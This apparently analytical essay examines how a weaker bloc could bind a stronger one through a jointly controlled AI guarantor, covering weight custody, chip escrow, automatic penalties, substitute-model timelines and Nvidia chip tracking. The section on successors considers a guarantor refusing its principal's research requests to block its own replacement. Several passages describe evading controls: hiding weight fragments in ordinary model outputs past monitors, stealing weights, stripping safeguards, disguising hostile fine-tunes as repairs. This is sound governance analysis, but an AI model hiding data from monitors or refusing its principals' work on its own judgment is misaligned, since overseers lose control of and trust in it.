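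Hosting each other's chips deters a breach only if seized chips stop working. Suppose bloc A owns 80% of the world's chips and bloc B owns 20%, and each hosts 10% of the world total for the other. If each seizes the chips it hosts and they still work, A still has 80% and B still has 20%. Harack and colleagues mention mechanisms for disabling seized chips and compare them to permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized people from using nuclear weapons. With such mechanisms, A would lose an eighth of its chips and B would lose half, so equal deposits put much more pressure on the weaker bloc. To risk half of its own chips, A would have to place 40% of the world total in B's territory.

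### More copies or fewer

Extra copies protect B against a shutdown, but they also give A more places to steal the weights from. Suppose each site has a 10% chance per year of being shut down and a 5% chance per year of having its weights stolen, and that these risks are independent.

| Full copies | Chance that every site shuts down | Chance of a theft from at least one site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
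| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

The second copy removes most of the risk of a shutdown, but each further copy adds almost as much risk of theft as the one before. Theft is also harder to reverse than a shutdown, because a closed site can reopen but B can never be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file. The risk of secret retraining also grows with each added site, since A needs only one where it can change the weights unseen.

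Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that confining a model's weights to a small number of monitored sites is the most promising way for one state to know about every running copy of another state's model. They rate this as moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. Each site's security would have to withstand insiders, including the host country's government.

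That condition is hard to meet. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study which found that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable attackers. They also warn that someone who inspects all the data leaving a site may still not understand it, so A might hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. B could ask for a limit on outgoing data. If the weights fill 500 gigabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, smuggling them out this way would take at least 500 days, but the limit would not stop soldiers from carrying out the disks.

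Scher and Thiergart mention two alternatives that would allow more sites. The parties could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough. More speculatively, a central site could run one layer of the model while other sites ran the rest, so every use of the model would pass through the central site. This would work only if that layer were very hard to reproduce, and the experiments on splitting models suggest it might not be.

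B's best compromise is probably two or three running copies outside A's territory, with encrypted backups in many more places and the key shares stored separately from both. A may well refuse, because it would then depend on foreign governments to keep the guarantor running. If A insists on a copy at home, B could agree to one that gives advice but can't release money. A could steal that copy but couldn't use it to take B's income.

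### A shared model in several countries

Allies who build a model together also have to decide who should hold it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explores a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would jointly pay for the most expensive training runs. Members could use the finished model through a central service, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member state. These organisations could run the model, offer it to local users and fine-tune it (retrain it slightly for a particular purpose).

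The choice between using a central service and holding its own copy of the AI matters a great deal to a weaker member, because the country that runs a central service can cut it off overnight. That country can't easily cut off a member that already has the weights and the chips to run them.

Belfield compares the licensed entities to power stations that receive enriched uranium from a central plant. An international agency would monitor them to prevent copying and some dangerous kinds of fine-tuning, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency watches for missing nuclear material. The task is harder than this comparison suggests, because copying a model leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing.

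Allowing licensed entities to fine-tune a guarantor is also more dangerous than allowing them to fine-tune an ordinary model, because an entity in A's territory could disguise a change in A's favour as a routine repair. A and B could let licensed entities run the guarantor but let only the custodians change it. They could still allow fine-tuning of the project's other models.

Belfield's partnership would divide power unequally. The training clusters would be in the United States, which would probably make the main decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. Belfield considers unanimous decisions, majority voting and votes weighted by funding, but thinks any of them could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Licensed entities might receive chips only after the project had trained on them and moved to newer ones, so the country with the main cluster would keep its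 advantage.

The other members could withdraw, and some of them make chips or chip-making machines that the United States needs. Belfield suggests that they could start a rival project, but doubts that the East Asian allies could replace American military protection. A threat to leave is therefore weakest when the member depends on the strong principal for something more important than AI.

Spreading the training cluster itself across several countries would make it harder for one government to take control. Belfield objects that this would cost more, weaken security, complicate monitoring and make it harder to show that nobody was training a secret model. In one experiment cited in the paper, a model with 1.3 billion weights took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. That slowdown would matter in a race to build the best model, but it would matter much less for occasional repairs to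 a guarantor.

### Compute escrow

A could also give up control of some of its chips and keep using them. In the compute escrow that Patell and Guest describe, the United States would house many AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it had little control, but could still train and run models on them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host might seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

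Chips avoid a problem with holding money in escrow. A would eventually want its money back, and it could wait until the money was returned before breaking its word. A can keep using its chips while they are abroad, so it can leave them there indefinitely.

Harack and colleagues describe a related idea, a neutral data centre controlled by a third state or an international body. A and B would both monitor it, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Its main purpose would be to check compliance. For example, A could show that a military model met the agreed rules without letting B see the model. States could also move ordinary AI work there, and a state that left the agreement would then risk losing the chips it had placed in the centre. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could increase their deposits gradually and in step.

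They would also consider building centres in several countries, so that no host could demand favours by threatening to close the only one. They think construction could start immediately, but nobody has publicly shown how to make such a site secure enough.

Each side might insist on the right to wipe or destroy every storage device in the centre if an attacker tried to capture its secrets. That right is reasonable if the centre only checks compliance, but it would be a mistake if the centre also held the only copy of the guarantor, because A could end the bargain by destroying that copy. B would need an encrypted backup elsewhere and enough friendly custodians to unlock it.

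If A is much stronger, it might try to recapture its chips. Patell and Guest's partial remedy is for the host to destroy the chips when an attack begins. The host would have to notice the attack in time and dare to act. Chips that need regular licences from abroad would be safer, because they would stop working even if the host did nothing. But A has no reason to recapture the chips if it can manage without them.

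### When A keeps most of its chips at home

Suppose A has 70% of the world's chips at home and another 10% in C's territory, where C will disable them if A breaks the bargain. If A could train a substitute for the guarantor in 12 months with all of its chips, it would need less than 14 months without the hosted ones. A could also finish the substitute at home before breaking the bargain, so that it would lose the hosted chips only after it no longer needed them to train it.

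Losing them would still cost A money. If 1% of the world's chips earns its owner 1 unit a year, on top of the income from the joint project, and new chips stay useful for four years, the deposit is worth about 34 today. As calculated earlier, A must stand to lose 200 to stay in the bargain if it can leave without delay for an outside option of 70. A deposit of 34 is enough only if the outside option is below about 53.

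The next table shows what happens if A places more of its chips abroad. The last column uses the earlier formula with an outside option of 70, and assumes A earns 30 a year while it trains the substitute.

| A's chips at home | A's chips abroad | Months to train a substitute at home | Value of the deposit | Deposit needed if A starts training only after it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 14 | 34 | 155 |
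| 60% | 20% | 16 | 69 | 148 |
| 40% | 40% | 24 | 138 | 124 |
| 20% | 60% | 48 | 206 | 62 |

If A can't start training the substitute before it leaves, the deposit is large enough once about half of A's chips are abroad. If A can train the substitute before leaving, the deposit must be worth 200, so A would have to keep about 58 percentage points of its 80% share of the world's chips abroad. Patell and Guest worry that a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive state would be too large for any government to accept. A country with four-fifths of the world's chips is unlikely to send most of them abroad.

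Another difficulty is that A could use its remote access to the hosted chips to help train the substitute. As a possible remedy, Scher and Thiergart discuss limiting how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering questions in text, but not for taking part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. The host could enforce this limit without seeing A's programs, probably with only minor changes to existing technology. But the limit would also make the chips less useful to A, and compute escrow is appealing because A loses so little by agreeing to it.

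The deposit also loses value as the chips age. If the chips have only two years of use left, the deposit is worth 19 instead of 34. A would have to keep sending new chips, and could gradually free itself by stopping. B should therefore insist that a missed delivery count as a breach, so that C can respond while the deposit still has most of its value.

B might do better to keep control of the chips' operating licences outside A's territory than to keep some of the chips there. Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements for controlling the system that issues these licences. If A controls it, A can leave the agreement and keep all its chips running. If B controls it, A may find its chips very hard to restart after leaving, and the result is similar if several parties share control through a jointly held key. In the example, either of the last two arrangements would put all of A's chips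 at risk, including the 70% at home.

A would then have to trust foreigners with most of its computing power. Harack and colleagues think states might accept this if the risk were mutual, as it is in nuclear deterrence. But if licences required every key holder's approval, the loss of one key would end them all, which is the same risk as with custodians. A might also be able to remove simple locks from whole racks of chips. Locks inside the chips would be harder to remove, but they are still years away.

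### Automatic degradation

Punishment of A could be automatic, like the return of sanctions in the Iran agreement, so that it didn't depend on whether C dared to act. Patell and Guest describe "automatic degradation", in which evidence of a breach triggers a mechanism that locks or damages assets the offender values, such as weapons, financial systems or AI systems. In their simplest example, a switch cuts the power to important military data centres if the United States launches a first strike. They note that a non-automatic version may already exist, because the Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon has gained access to American infrastructure.

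Even rare false alarms could make this a bad deal for A. Suppose A loses 200 for a breach, and each year there is a 5% chance that a false alarm triggers the same loss. A would then lose an average of 10 a year to false alarms. That is its whole gain from the bargain, because when it signed it expected 50 a year inside and 40 outside. Even a 1% chance would use up a fifth of the gain.

The parties could lock the assets for a limited time instead of destroying them, so that a false alarm would do less damage. This would also weaken the punishment for a real breach, unless the lock continued until the custodians had investigated. Patell and Guest are unsure whether anyone should have the power to stop the punishment. A very powerful state might force whoever held that power to use it, but a false alarm could be disastrous if nobody held it.

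B might also raise false alarms deliberately, because it could gain from disabling A's assets. Patell and Guest think it may be harder to fake a digitally signed message than to block a real one, which would favour A, since A only has to stop the alarm from arriving. With sensors that detect radar signals or vibrations in the ground, it may be easier to create a false alarm than to hide an attack completely, which would favour B. The parties could make silence trigger the punishment too, but then a broken cable might lock A's assets.

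A narrow trigger would be more reliable. Patell and Guest, discussing weapons that can't fire first, point out that a system can determine its own location more easily than whether an attack has taken place. With an AI guarantor, it is similarly easier to check whether the chips have left the building than whether A has treated B unfairly. The parties would still have to agree on the trigger, and each would have a reason to propose one it secretly knew how to fool.

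Even a reliable trigger covers only the assets that A has connected to it, and A could build new ones and leave them unconnected. Patell and Guest expect the cost of building them to discourage A somewhat. They also suggest that the trigger could respond to any attempt to build AI systems outside the arrangement. But someone would have to detect the attempt first, and A could do much of the work before anyone noticed.

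## How long it takes to build a substitute

The exit delays used so far, from zero to twelve years, were assumptions. The actual delay depends on whether A lacks a model as capable as the guarantor, chips to train or run it on, or the guarantor's accounts, records and standing with other parties. Researchers have measured the wait for a capable model quite carefully but know less about the wait for chips. Nobody has measured how long it takes to replace an AI guarantor in its job, because no AI guarantor exists yet.

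### Waiting for a free model

A may be able to download a substitute instead of building one. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are usually better. If the guarantor is as good as the best closed model on the day of signing, the lag between closed and open models is roughly how long A must wait for a free model of the same ability.

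That gap averaged four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI, whose index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each day in that period, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. This standard is lenient, because they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If its main score had to be higher, the gap would be six months. A simpler calculation gives a similar gap of about seven months, since the open models were 8 points behind on average and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the rise in the best score at 14 points a year.

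*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer and shorter estimate of the lag. It uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model, but it was then 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If A doesn't trust a rival's model with its affairs, it may have to wait the extra three months.

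The wait also depends on which skill the substitute needs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open model GLM-5.2 on hacking. On short tasks it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier, but on longer attacks it matched one released seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a similar gap for its successor, GLM-5.3. The work of a guarantor that handles long disputes may be more like the longer tasks.

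All these figures could be too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. It also notes that companies sometimes hold back their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month gap into one of nearly eight months. The figures also depend on developers continuing to publish weights. If they stopped, A would have to train its own model or buy one.

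However, A wouldn't have to wait for anyone if it is home to the companies that make the best closed models, as it may be, or if it obtained the guarantor's own weights. Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove restraints added by training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough effort can defeat any model's safeguards.

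### Training with fewer chips

If no existing model is suitable, A has to train one. Hardware controls can limit how many chips A uses, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed falls by two thirds every year, a model that takes 900 chips to train today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after.

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimated the requirement fell by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply a halving every six to eight months, or a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. But one of the three, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running a model, not of training it. That estimate is based on the fall in the price of using open-weight models, excluding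 the part due to cheaper hardware.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from another index. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute used. On a weighted average of these lines, the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 a year, halving every two months. The author chose the weights by judgement, and the median line gives a factor of only 16.

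Two models in Epoch AI's data show why such estimates vary so much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, scored 142.0 after an estimated 33 trillion trillion calculations. Three months later, a new version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with about an eighth as many. At that pace, the requirement would fall by a factor of nearly 4,000 a year, which is hardly believable. Claude may not have been the most efficient model of its day, and outsiders can only estimate how much computing power a closed model used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reduces such distortions by fitting a line only where it has at least three models of similar ability, but three is still very few.

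The gains also may not come with time at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes. Developers moved to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more in large training runs than in small ones. If that is right, a small secret project would gain less than average, which would help B.

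Suppose A has some uncontrolled chips, but only a tenth or a hundredth of what it would need to train a substitute today. The next table shows how long A would have to wait before it could start training.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Wait if A has a tenth of the chips | Wait if A has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 40 months | 80 months |
| Factor of 3 | 25 months | 50 months |
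| Factor of 6 | 15 months | 31 months |
| Factor of 16 | 10 months | 20 months |
| Factor of 60 | 7 months | 13 months |

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates matters more to B than whether A has a tenth or a hundredth of the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the range at 3 to 60. It warns that limits on computing power would probably stop working at some point, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

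Running a substitute takes far less hardware than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best AI within a year. If hardware controls exempt gaming cards, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, A could run a free substitute on them even if every data-centre chip complied with the agreed rules.

### When A needs more chips

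A could also get more uncontrolled chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the chips sold in the last nine months have about as much computing power as all earlier ones together. A could therefore complete its exit faster by leaving the controls out of its new chips. In the earlier example, with steady production, half of A's computing power was uncontrolled after four years. If production grew at the world rate, that would take nine months.

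The two trends also compound. If the computing power needed for a substitute falls by a factor of 3 a year while A's uncontrolled chips grow by a factor of 2.5, the share of the needed computing power that A has grows by a factor of 7.5 a year. If A starts with a tenth of what it needs, it could begin building the substitute after 14 months, compared with 25 if its supply of uncontrolled chips stayed the same.

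But this requires factories that will supply A. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. A would compete with buyers such as Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A government could order domestic factories to serve it first, but the order would not cover chips made abroad.

If A had to build its own factories, the delay would be much longer. As a rough guess, a large data centre might take one to three years and a chip factory three to five. A state that also had to learn to make the chipmaking machines might need a decade. A government in a hurry might shorten the construction, but the learning would be harder to speed up.

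A shortage of chips doesn't always hold back a country's models for as long as this suggests. Ansari writes that the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Four years later, the leading open-weight model was Chinese and only about three months behind. This is weak evidence against the controls in an agreement between A and B, though, because export restrictions alone don't reveal chips that arrive through third countries or stop buyers from renting computing power. Chips that can't run without a licence would be harder to get around.

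Hardware projects are also easier to notice than a download. Ansari lists electricity use and infrared images as ways to find large undeclared data centres. Neither shows what the chips are doing, since a weather simulation can use as much power as AI training. Software can tell the two apart with 95% accuracy when the owner cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against an owner who is trying to hide the training. B might therefore learn that A is building a large data centre well before learning what it is for.

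### A capable model is not yet a guarantor

Benchmarks test whether a model can do the work, but not whether anyone will let it. In the joint project, the guarantor may hold the codes that release money from a bank, years of accounts and past rulings, and connections to the software that runs the plants. The bank, the customers and bloc C would also have to accept a substitute's instructions.

A can prepare some of this in secret. It could send each invoice it receives to both the guarantor and the substitute, and correct the substitute whenever their answers differ. After a year of this, the substitute might be ready to take over the accounts overnight. If A runs the plants, it can also test the connections to their software.

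The codes are harder to get, because a more capable model isn't necessarily better at obtaining them. If the custodians hold them, A has to persuade or coerce the custodians, or set up a new bank account and convince the customers to pay into it. How long that takes depends on how the custodians or customers see the dispute. C may never pay if it has promised to recognize only the original guarantor, but it may accept the substitute the same day if it depends on A for its defence.

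B should therefore give the guarantor work that needs other parties' consent, such as certifying A's exports to C. However intelligent a substitute is, it is useless for this work until C believes its certificates, whereas it could schedule A's own factories as soon as it runs.

### When a better model arrives

Even if nobody alters the guarantor, newer models will overtake it. Suppose the guarantor scores 150 on Epoch AI's index when it is the best model available. If the best score rises by 14 points a year and open models stay 8 points behind, after a year the best closed model will score 164 and the best open one 156. A will want to use these newer models for its most valuable work, and the guarantor will control a shrinking share of what A cares about.

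The custodians could replace the guarantor with a newer model every year. That would be expensive, because the computing power needed for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a leading model three years later would need 125 times as much. Each replacement could also lose the guarantee by mistake. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it, there is only about a 60% chance that the first ten all do.

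Guarantors might solve this succession problem by helping to build only successors that will also uphold the bargain. A would then have to work on a replacement without its best AI. If no other AI could do such research, this might slow A down considerably.

But A can use other models. Patell and Guest mention that the American government has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A state with four suppliers loses little if one system refuses. Even a state with none could wait four to seven months for an open-weight model as good as today's guarantor, and that model would not be bound by any commitment to B. Refusals by successive guarantors don't lengthen the delay either. If each new guarantor is half a year ahead of the open-weight models, A's own line of models can stay half a year behind and keep improving.

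The refusal would hurt A more if the gap widened. Patell and Guest consider whether a small lead in AI could grow much larger, because better AI helps build better AI. If the joint project had such a lead, A might be unable to catch up without the guarantor's help. If A's own companies had the lead, A would already own an unrestrained model, and the guarantor's refusal would achieve nothing.

The guarantor would also have to recognize when a request would help A replace it. A cheaper way to train models would help A build any successor, whether or not that successor keeps the bargain, and A could ask for the method without mentioning a replacement. If the guarantor refused all such research, it would become less useful to A, giving A another reason to turn to other models.

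For the proposal to work against a strong principal, every model capable of such research would need the same restriction. Open-weight models make this very difficult because, as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably recall copies once they are public. The parties could instead use chip controls to stop models without the restriction from running. The guarantee would then depend on those controls, and the guarantor's refusal would add little.

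### What the delays are worth

The next table applies the condition for staying in the bargain to these delays, to show how far they would keep A from leaving. It uses the same figures as before and counts the whole delay as time after A has left.

| What A lacks | Delay | A stays if its outside option is below | Forfeit needed if the outside option is 70 | Basis for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
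| Nothing | None | 50 | 200 | Applies if A has an equally good model ready |
| An equally capable model | 4–7 months | 50.7–51.3 | 176–186 | Measured |
| A model, access and connections | 12–18 months | 52.2–53.4 | 142–160 | Guess |
| Nine-tenths of the chips it needs | 7–40 months | 51.2–58.4 | 82–177 | Calculated from disputed estimates |
| A chip industry of its own | 8 years | 76 | None | Guess |

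The measured delays barely change A's decision. A seven-month delay raises the outside option at which A leaves from 50 to 51.3. If A's outside option is 70, the delay lowers the forfeit needed to keep A from leaving from 200 to 176. B still gains about 13 to 23 from the measured delays, at 40 a year.

Even this overstates how much the gap between open and closed models deters A. A can stay in the bargain and collect its 50 a year while it waits for someone to publish a good enough model. A makes no preparations that B could detect, and the substitute is ready when A leaves. So the wait delays A's earliest exit but doesn't make leaving less attractive.

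Dividing custody of the AI's weights and requiring approval to retrain it don't lengthen the time a strong party needs to build a substitute. These controls therefore probably protect against a substitute for only months, unless the strong party also needs something that only the original AI can unlock.

Chip controls might add years to the delay, especially if A's existing chips stop working when it leaves and it can't make others. That depends on A not having built a secret supply beforehand, and on the most uncertain number in the table. With an outside option of 70 and no forfeit, A stays only if the delay is longer than about six and a half years, so it would leave if it could build its own chip industry in five.

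## What present controls and disputes show

Nobody has built the jointly controlled chips described earlier, so the nearest evidence comes from controls held by a single company or state. The main example is software from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, that can report where its chips are. The US government generally forbids selling Nvidia's advanced chips to Chinese companies without a licence, and many members of Congress want the chips tracked to prevent smuggling.

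These controls can show whether the technology works and how people react to it, but not whether two rivals could run it together. The state with the most computing power imposes them on a weaker one, whereas B is the weaker party and needs a way to restrict A.

### How a chip shows where it is

Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, is a free program that the owner of a data centre installs on its machines. Nvidia describes how it checks that a chip is genuine:

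1. The program collects measurements of the chip's built-in software and settings.
2. The chip signs these with a certificate that Nvidia vouches for.
3. An Nvidia server compares the measurements with a record that Nvidia made when it built the software.
4. The server reports a pass or a fail.

The check runs every day, or whenever the owner asks. A pass attests that a real Nvidia chip with unaltered software gave the answer, but it doesn't reveal where the chip is.

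Signal delays can help verify where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method, drawing on Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (a thousandth of a second).

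Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal can't have travelled more than 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. To make it seem closer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and use it in a device near the server.

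Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's location estimates are about as precise as ordinary internet location services. That is often enough to tell one country from another. If A kept chips in C's territory as a deposit, B could use this method to check that nobody had shipped them home. But it wouldn't reveal that soldiers had taken over the building, because the chips would still be in the same place.

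The method is also cheap. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It thinks the necessary software could be ready in as little as six months, whereas engineers would need years to put off-switches or a flexHEG into new chips.

Older chips are a weakness here too. Fleet Intelligence works with Nvidia's last three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attestation works only with Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based location on the H100, a Hopper chip, so it may be possible to close the gap.

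### Who holds the control

Nvidia first offered the program in December 2025 as an option for customers. Nvidia stressed that it could only read data from the chips, not change how they worked. It also said the chips contained no kill switches, which would let somebody disable them remotely, or back doors, which would give somebody hidden access.

In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the program if they want to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which are in short supply. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would also require some cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI to use the program. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking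 as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these companies would use it to prove to the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where, and that Nvidia would inspect some sites in person.

Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 processors. That is a small share of what it sells. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies alone between December 2025 and May 2026.

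Nvidia has given no starting date for the new requirement and has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also hasn't disclosed any penalty for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Nvidia controls the most important parts of the system, because it vouches for the chips' certificates and runs the server that passes or fails them. The chips' owner installs the program and can read its code. By default, the owner doesn't have to share the chips' locations with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). No second state holds a key or has to approve anything. If A and B used the system as it is, and Nvidia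 were in A's territory, B would have to trust a company that A could give orders to.

Cloud companies accept the tracking because they want more chips. This gives the supplier the same kind of power over them that a guarantor would have over A, with the same weakness. An owner who removes the program keeps all its existing chips in working order and loses only its place in the queue for new ones, which means little to a state that can make its own.

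### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make tracking a legal duty rather than a condition of doing business with Nvidia. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Huizenga, one of the sponsors, in *UNANIMOUS*. Unnamed people told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that by early December the leaders of both houses and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

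The Commerce Department would have to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a forbidden user. The duty may be lighter than it sounds, because the text allows inspections or sworn statements from companies instead of signals from the chips, according to Infobae, which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Signals are the hardest of the three to evade, and in September the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found that they were also the cheapest. A company that preferred not to know where its chips were might still choose sworn statements.

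Chipmakers fought the bill for more than a year. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called its tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full feasibility review. In March 2026, the association called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Some critics thought the bill's 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design take two to three years.

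The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replied that prototypes already worked on H100 chips. It also argued that nobody can meet the industry's demand to validate the technology at global scale first while the industry opposes deploying it. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

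Nvidia can hardly call tracking unworkable after announcing on 30 November that it requires customers to use it. But customers who want to keep their partner status have little reason to cheat, so tracking 100,000 of their chips provides little evidence of how the system would perform against a state that was trying to deceive it.

The industry's other objection has held up better. Foreign customers may not trust chips that report to an American company, and may buy Chinese ones instead once those are good enough. The tracking would then not cover the chips they use. B should take this seriously, because A will react the same way to any control it can't inspect.

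### Finding a chip without being able to stop it

Even if the bill becomes law, it will only help the government find smuggled chips, which will keep working. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process, postponed any decision on slowing chips until a later study, and exempted consumer hardware.

In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. Only tracking is now close to becoming law. He says he will return to the licence requirement next year with a bill that would make every advanced processor verify its licence to operate.

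That would resemble the off-switches that Petrie proposed, with one government in charge of the licences. This could be worse for B than having no off-switch. Suppose all of B's chips come from a manufacturer in A's territory and need A's licence to run. If A leaves the bargain and B retaliates, A could respond by turning off B's computers, but B could not do the same to A. Licensing would protect B only if the chips also needed B's signature, and nothing in Foster's description suggests that he would require a foreign government's signature.

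Tracking a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, where the chips are where they should be. New US Commerce Department rules restricting remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and two days earlier the department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard.

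Congress is considering several further measures, and they differ in how far they could stop a restricted buyer.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on a restricted buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | In use | Smuggling becomes riskier |
| Remote-access rules | In force | Renting chips abroad becomes harder |
| Chip Security Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Smuggling becomes riskier, but smuggled chips still work |
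| AI Overwatch Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Legal purchases of the best chips stop for at least 18 months |
| Match Act | Agreed for the defence bill | Building a rival chip industry takes longer |
| Foster's licensing bill | Planned for 2027 | Unlicensed chips stop working |

Only the last of these would affect chips that a buyer already has. The others slow the buyer down or raise its costs, and buyers have so far found ways around the existing limits. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China in three months. Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters much, and said in October that the known cases were tiny compared with the computing power China already had.

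Both could be right, because a billion dollars' worth of chips might be a small part of China's total and still be enough for one secret project. Such a leak would matter most to B if A already had a stolen copy of the guarantor to run on them.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, gives an idea of how slowly a government can act without reliable tracking. American authorities began it in 2024 because they suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has counted every chip. The case is still open two years later. If B needed two years to establish that A had moved some chips, A could have finished a substitute AI in the meantime.

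### How China reacted

China objected to chip tracking when little of it was in place. TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors into Chinese systems. Nvidia firmly denied it. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company's argument that chips should have no back doors or kill switches because hackers would find a way to use them.

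The accusation became public in the summer of 2025, when the Chip Security Act was a new bill and Nvidia had not announced its tracking program. The bill probably contributed to China's suspicion, according to Transformer, although neither the bill nor delay-based tracking requires a back door. A reader's comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology, who was sceptical of the accusation because China's announcement gave so little detail.

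It is hard to know how sincere China's concern was. A government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips gains from casting doubt on foreign ones, and China was reportedly trying to triple its production of AI chips within a year. B would face the same uncertainty if A complained that B had hidden a switch in the guarantor's chips. B couldn't easily tell whether A was afraid or preparing an excuse to leave.

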